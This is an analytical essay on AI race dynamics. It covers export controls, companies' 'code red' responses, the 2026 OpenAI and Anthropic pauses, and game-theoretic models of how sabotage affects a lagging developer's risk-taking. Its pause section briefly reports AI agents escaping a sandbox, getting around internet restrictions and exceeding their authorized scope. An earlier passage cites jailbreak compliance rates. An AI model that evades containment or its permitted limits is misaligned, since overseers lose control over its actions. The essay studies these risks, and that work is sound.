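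Most of the leading Chinese developers stayed in the race. DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 of Nvidia's slower chips, and described at length how it got more out of them. At least one company, the Beijing start-up 01.AI, pulled back. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in early 2025 that it would stop training the very largest models and concentrate on smaller ones. This looks like the exit that patent-race models predict for a company facing high costs and a wide gap. But 01.AI was also losing at home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which faced the same export controls.

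In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model doesn't refuse it. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. The testers work for the government that imposed the controls, but bias is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

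Weak safeguards do not necessarily mean that a developer is gambling, however. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, an American network equipment company, tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, which blocked none. On the same kind of test, the failure rate was 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although no government had cut off either company's chip supply.

To show that the controls led a company to take more risks, one would have to compare its safeguards before and after them. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have no earlier record because both started in 2023, after the first controls. The controls also applied to all of China, so there is no unaffected group of Chinese developers for comparison. DeepSeek may have weak safeguards because it is small, because it publishes its models for anyone to modify, or because its customers don't ask for more. Any of these could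 be true without the controls.

To isolate their effect, researchers would need to run the same tests on one company's models from before and after a particular tightening, and on the models of a similar company with a large stock of older chips. Even then, the tests would mostly measure the risk of misuse, while the race models are about disasters that harm every developer. How readily an AI model answers harmful questions is also only a rough guide to how carefully a company trains and tests it.

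### Developers that learned they had slipped

The best-documented case of a company accepting more risk because it felt behind is probably Google in 2023. The New York Times reported in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that Google's managers had declared a "code red". A month later, the newspaper described an internal presentation with a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept when releasing AI products. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that a senior AI governance manager had overruled reviewers on her team who thought that Google's chatbot, Bard, was not ready and could cause harm. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

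If Bloomberg's sources were right, this was a small gamble. The reviewers worried about bad answers, not a catastrophe that would ruin Google and everyone else. Google also lagged more in products than in research. Its researchers had been building large language models for years, so speeding up mostly meant releasing what it already had, and skipping a review was an easy way to do that.

By late 2025, the positions had changed. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and in early December The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" of his own in a memo to staff. He told them to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and to delay work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, later that month.

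This fits Hörner's endless race, in which a company tries harder when it fears its rival will pull away for good. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI gambled. The reported memo moved people from side projects to the main product, a change in effort that a company can make without dropping any safety tests. Releasing so soon after the memo may well have left less time for testing, but outsiders can't see how much testing OpenAI would otherwise have done.

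### The pauses of 2026

In the simplest race models, developers take the least care when they are close together. In 2026, the two American developers that had been racing each other most visibly both slowed down.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios reported a two-week pause for one kind of training. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI then paused a much wider range of work on its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In *People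 must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had hurt it competitively and that it had paused without knowing what standards its rivals were applying.

On the same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and that it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

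Anthropic's delay fits the models better than it first appears to. Amodei writes that the company has several times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, so he sees Anthropic as a leader giving up some of its lead, as the Armstrong model predicts. A leader three months ahead could spend six weeks on precautions and still be ahead of a rival that took none. Against Chinese developers 6 to 12 months behind, six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead.

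It is also hard to say how much Anthropic slowed down. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentator points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The company's October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and Anthropic released new models in September and on November 9. The commentator still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer improving its models at that rate can pause and still make more progress than it did the year before.

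OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain this way, because it had no comfortable lead to spend.

### Why close rivals might stop

Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's two pauses, since each followed an incident within weeks. Roussel and colleagues' model shows how much difference an incident could make. In the model, a developer that expects its rival to race whatever happens will still pause if C, the loss it assigns to a disaster, is high enough. The table gives the smallest C at which pausing is the better choice, calculated from the paper's payoffs with e = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. The first column uses the paper's 15% risk from racing, and the second uses 30% with the same speed advantage.

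| Developer's position | Smallest C, 15% risk | Smallest C, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 0.05 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Level | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| Behind by 0.05 | 11.3 | 4.1 |

If an incident convinces a developer that racing is twice as dangerous as it thought, the C required for it to stop falls by about two-thirds. Two developers can therefore each decide to stop even if the gap between them and their desire to win stay the same. It always takes the most fear to stop the laggard, so the same incident could make the leader pause while a close rival keeps racing.

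This doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's delay. Amodei says the company delayed to meet a higher standard, not because of an incident or a credible concern about one. Incidents at other companies may still have changed his estimate of the risk.

Public pressure is another possible explanation. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival labs after employees had resigned and former researchers had published warnings. A joint pause would be closer to the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model than anything OpenAI did alone. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that can't serve all its customers may lose less by slowing down, although that doesn't explain why it would hold back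 a finished model.

Amodei's version of the pressure argument is that safety helps a company compete. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and the companies they turned down became more interested in that practice after the recruits told them why. If he is right, precautions put a company at less of a disadvantage than the safety-performance trade-off assumes, and close rivals could raise their safety levels together. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but thinks the resulting standard is far too low and that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race.

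Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that the delay cost little. The same skeptical commentator notes that a major index was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay.

Liability is the explanation with the least direct evidence. A company that has to pay for the damage its agents do loses money even if it wins the race, which should make it more careful. Amodei wants existing liability law to stay in place, but he gives security and alignment, not the threat of lawsuits, as his main reasons for the delay. thezvi calls liability vital but says it "cannot do the job on its own".

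## Sabotage as a setback that changes several things at once

Unlike a chip shortage or a rival's good product, a deliberate attack on an AI project can destroy work, anger the target, lead it to hide its progress and leave it expecting another attack. In the race models, some of these changes make the laggard more cautious and others make it take more risks.

### Two plans that rely on the threat of sabotage

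In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They think the big AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat that no superpower would stay passive while a rival built a lead too large to close.

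The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan in July 2026 that also depends on sabotage. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) until 2040. The United States and China would pause software progress but keep adding computing power. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists other principles of the plan, including publishing research and letting several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities. Each country would also build its new data centers where the other could disable them without killing anyone, so the new computing power would be lost if the deal broke down.

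Both plans are meant to work without an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that the threat alone could make countries police themselves. According to the paper, such a regime would probably be safer than an arms race, although a country could still build an AI system with dangerous goals.

The MAIM plan mainly threatens the leader, and in the Armstrong model, slowing the leader usually makes a disaster more likely. The strikes on China that Wilkins reported on would instead set back a developer that is already behind.

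### Whether the target would back down

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims, for the case in which the United States leads and China attacks. He gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
- China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
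- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the argument describes what will happen. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. The target's response matters most in this case, though the case includes military escalation as well as faster AI development.

Delaney expects the target to back down mainly because he thinks Americans care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating AI. A deal that left both countries as major powers would satisfy most American aims, and the government could say it was slowing down because of safety worries. China might also slow its work in return. If China attacked while racing ahead, he expects the United States would escalate.

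But the United States might think that China was bluffing, move its work to places that are harder to attack, or have leaders who see giving way as weakness. Delaney also points out that a government that expected to be attacked and then to back down might prefer not to race, at least not visibly. Hiding the race could remove the leader's extra care, which in most of the models depends on seeing how far behind its rival is.

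*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes nearly the same gamble as the models. It warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It doesn't estimate how likely this is.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that anyone would carry out the threat in the AI Futures Project's plan. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers, but it would lose its own, and much of both economies would be destroyed. The United States might also have saved copies of its best systems, which would give it a head start in the race to rebuild.

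The destruction would also leave China further behind. Forethought calculates that under the plan, China would have about half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much afterward, because the United States would hold far more in reserve. If the chance of winning were proportional to computing power, China's chance would fall from 33% to 9%. A laggard therefore has little reason to carry out a threat that would set it back more than its rival.

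Leaving the computing power intact is also dangerous. According to the plan's estimate, ten times as much computing power makes AI-driven AI research about five times as fast. The plan would multiply the world's computing power by about 100 between 2030 and 2033, so a burst of progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks, leaving a laggard very little time to wait and see.

### A formal model of the decision to attack

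*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) has the formal model closest to these plans. In its model, State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A can signal that it is restrained, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive conflict.

In a simplified calculation, B loses 1 if it loses its sovereignty and 0.3 if there is a conflict, which would certainly prevent the larger loss. B then attacks if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that A is aggressive. An earlier attack could make B more likely to attack by giving it good reason to think that A had become less restrained.

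The game models the decision to attack but not how carefully the target develops AI afterward, so any prediction about that has to come from the race models.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model can represent a rival's threat to shut a firm down for good as an addition to the risk the firm already runs by racing above the safety threshold. With their example's parameters and a constant disaster rate of 0.4, both firms race, and a disaster is certain eventually. If any firm above the threshold also faces a 50% chance of being shut down within one unit of time, the combined rate is about 1.1. This is above the cutoff of 1, so a leader at the threshold waits for its rival, however far behind the rival falls.

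The leader has to believe the threat. If it expects attacks at only a quarter of that rate, the combined rate is about 0.575, and a setback to the laggard of more than about 0.03 is enough to end the truce. An attack that only delayed the firm would also deter less than one that shut it down for good.

### What an attack may change

The next table shows what the models predict for each possible effect of an attack on the laggard, assuming everything else stays the same.

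| What the attack changes | How the models represent it | Laggard's own risk-taking | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, and both sides know | Larger Δ | Usually rises slightly; can fall in very decisive races | Usually falls |
| Knowledge | One level lower in Stafford and colleagues' model | Stops at moderate enmity; rises at high enmity | Hardly changes at moderate enmity; rises sharply at high enmity |
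| Rate of progress | Lower α for the laggard | Unchanged if it was level; if already behind, it waits or gambles depending on enmity | Hardly changes if it was level; if already behind, falls at moderate enmity and stays high at high enmity |
| Usable technology | Lower 1 − σ1 | Falls if the weak version becomes too poor to be worth using | Falls if the gamble stops |
| Enmity | Higher e | Rises or stays the same | Rises or stays the same |
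| What the leader knows | Private information | Rises | Unchanged without luck; usually rises with it |
| Fear of another attack | Less to gain by waiting | Rises | Rises if the laggard starts to gamble |

It could matter a great deal whether a setback reduces a developer's knowledge or only its rate of progress. An attack on its computers slows its work, but its researchers keep what they know. Forethought makes this point about China, which would lose its computing power if the deal collapsed but keep what it had learned from published research.

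In Stafford and colleagues' example with an enmity of 0.9, one attack permanently stops one of two developers at level 2 from learning more. Both developers then use the weak version, and total disaster risk rises only from 6.8% to 6.9%. If the attack instead sends that developer back to level 1, the developer gambles, and the total risk is 41%.

### An attack that also angers the target

A real attack would change several rows of the table at once. In Stafford and colleagues' example, a laggard gambles approximately when e(1 − σ1) exceeds δ0, which is 0.11. The table shows what happens if an attack sends one of two tied developers back to level 1 and also raises enmity or damages the weak version. The damage applies only to the target's weak version, which is a change to the original model.

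| Effects of the attack | Enmity | 1 − σ1 | e(1 − σ1) | Laggard | Laggard's own risk per attempt | Total disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.098 | waits | no attempts | 7% |
| Lost knowledge and anger | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.126 | gambles | 11% | 41% |
| Lost knowledge, anger and damaged technology | 0.9 | 0.115 | 0.104 | waits | no attempts | 7% |
| The same, with extreme anger | 0.99 | 0.115 | 0.114 | gambles | 11% | 44% |

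Anger makes the laggard gamble instead of wait, but a more severe attack makes it wait again. Such an attack cuts the laggard's chance of winning per attempt from 3% to 0.5% but leaves the chance of disaster at 11%, so at an enmity of 0.9 the laggard no longer thinks an attempt is worthwhile.

When enmity is close to 1, the laggard still tries to win, even though it almost never does, because a disaster is hardly worse for it than losing. The total risk is then higher than before the sabotage, because more of the laggard's attempts end in disaster instead of a win. For this to happen, enmity has to be above 0.96 by the approximate test, or above about 0.98 when the whole game is solved.

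These margins are narrow. At an enmity of 0.9, the attack must reduce 1 − σ1 from 0.14 to about 0.12 or less to stop the rival from gambling. Reducing it only to 0.13 would do considerable damage, but the rival would still gamble. To choose the right amount of damage, the attacker would need to know how well its rival's unfinished technology works and how angry the rival will be, and the attack changes both.

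A failed attack can also be dangerous. A developer already one level behind waits when enmity is 0.7. If an attack does no damage but raises enmity to 0.9, total disaster risk rises from 7% to 41%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model produces a less extreme result. This table uses their payoffs with a decisiveness of 5 and starts from the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8.

| Result of the attack | Gap | Enmity | Laggard's own risk | Total disaster risk |
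|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2 | 0.8 | 55% | 47% |
| Succeeds, no anger | 0.5 | 0.8 | 56% | 33% |
| Succeeds, some anger | 0.5 | 0.9 | 64% | 41% |
| Succeeds, enmity at its maximum | 0.5 | 1 | 71% | 47% |
| Fails, some anger | 0.2 | 0.9 | 61% | 53% |

Here the attack makes the race safer unless it raises enmity to 1, which cancels the whole benefit. The model gives both sides the same enmity, so the leader also becomes less careful as enmity grows. If only the target's enmity rose, the leader would probably give up less of its extra care.

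The last row also describes a successful attack followed by equal retaliation. If the laggard loses 0.3 of its capability and then reduces the leader's by the same amount, the gap returns to 0.2 and the only remaining change is the anger. Total disaster risk is then 53%, higher than if nobody had attacked.

No experiment has measured how much an attack raises enmity between AI developers, so the rise from 0.7 to 0.9 is only an assumption.

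### Fear of the next attack

Fear of another attack matters most to a laggard that still hopes to catch up. Suppose its enmity is 0.9 and it thinks it has a 20% chance of winning if it waits, with no risk of disaster from the leader. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If 1 − σ1 is 0.14, the test gives 0.14 × 0.72 = 0.101, which is below 0.11, so the laggard waits.

If the laggard now expects further attacks to halve its chance of catching up, its expected loss from waiting rises to 0.81. The test gives 0.113, so the laggard gambles. The first attack may have done no lasting damage, but the laggard has less reason to wait. A laggard with no hope of catching up would not change its behavior, because it already expects to lose.

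Tan cites a similar effect from Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that people become more impatient as existential risk rises and so invest less in reducing it.

The attacker may also be afraid of retaliation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with a disaster rate of 0.9 keeps pacing unless the laggard's setback is larger than about 0.29. If the leader also expects retaliation that could put it out of business at any moment, with a 63% chance within one unit of time however fast it works, this limit falls to about 0.21. A setback of 0.25 would then make it race forever instead of waiting for its rival.

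The leading firm is more willing to wait if it expects to be attacked only for going too fast, and less willing if it expects to be attacked whatever it does. A government that has already used sabotage may struggle to convince its rival that it would attack only if provoked.

### When an attack destroys resources

A strike on computers or chip supplies takes away resources that a developer could have spent on either speed or safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how firms divide limited resources between the two. In their model, cutting the resources of each firm always delays AGI, but the effect on the chance that AGI, once built, causes a catastrophe depends on how many firms are competing.

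A firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, it expects AGI to do it more harm than good, but races anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Losing resources can therefore make AGI more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, a loss makes it safer. Restricting chips could thus make AGI more dangerous in a race between two national projects but safer in a crowded market of private companies.

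The result concerns a change in every firm's resources, such as a worldwide shortage, so it doesn't show what one laggard would do if it lost half its computers while its rivals kept theirs.

Dziuda's explanation also suggests that a damaged laggard would not leave if it could afford to continue. If an attack drove it out and its rivals took over its resources, the model predicts lower risk, because a market with fewer firms spends a smaller share of its resources on speed.

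The model also offers an alternative to sabotage. If a firm can convincingly commit to working more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. This supports Delaney's view that an attacker would have to restrain its own project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing may not be in a country's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race.

### How contestants respond to sabotage

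In a standard economic model of contests, people spend effort to win a prize, and each person's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. Sabotage makes the target's effort less effective. The table gives the equilibrium for two contestants and a prize worth 100.

| Effectiveness of the target's effort | Effort by each contestant | Target's chance of winning | Target's expected gain after effort |
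|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 50% | 22 | 33% | 11 |
| 25% | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 9% | 0.8 |

After the sabotage, the target puts in less effort, and so does its rival, which no longer needs to try as hard. The target doesn't quit, because a little effort is always worth something to it, but a fixed cost of taking part could make it drop out.

The pattern reverses if the stronger contestant is the target. Suppose one contestant's effort is twice as effective as the other's, and sabotage makes them equally effective. Each then increases its effort from 22 to 25. A MAIM attack on a leader could likewise make both countries work harder, because each would then have a good chance of winning.

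If skipping precautions is treated as a kind of effort that reduces safety, the contest model predicts that a sabotaged laggard becomes more careful, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues' model usually predicts that it becomes slightly less careful. The predictions differ because sabotage makes each unit of effort less effective in the contest model, while in the other it reduces the laggard's capability but not the performance it gains by cutting corners. An attack is therefore more likely to lead the laggard to take more risks if cutting corners still works afterward.

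Sabotage also benefits the saboteur less when there are more contestants. With two equal contestants, each expects to gain 25, and knocking out the other raises the survivor's expected gain to 100. With three, each expects about 11. Knocking one out raises this to 25 for both survivors, although only one of them spent resources on the sabotage and risked retaliation. A third country could therefore prefer to let another country attack.

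This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's plan, which would bring more countries to the frontier. Forethought worries that if Europe caught up, some of its data centers would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then enforce the deal against Europe without trusting its main rival to help.
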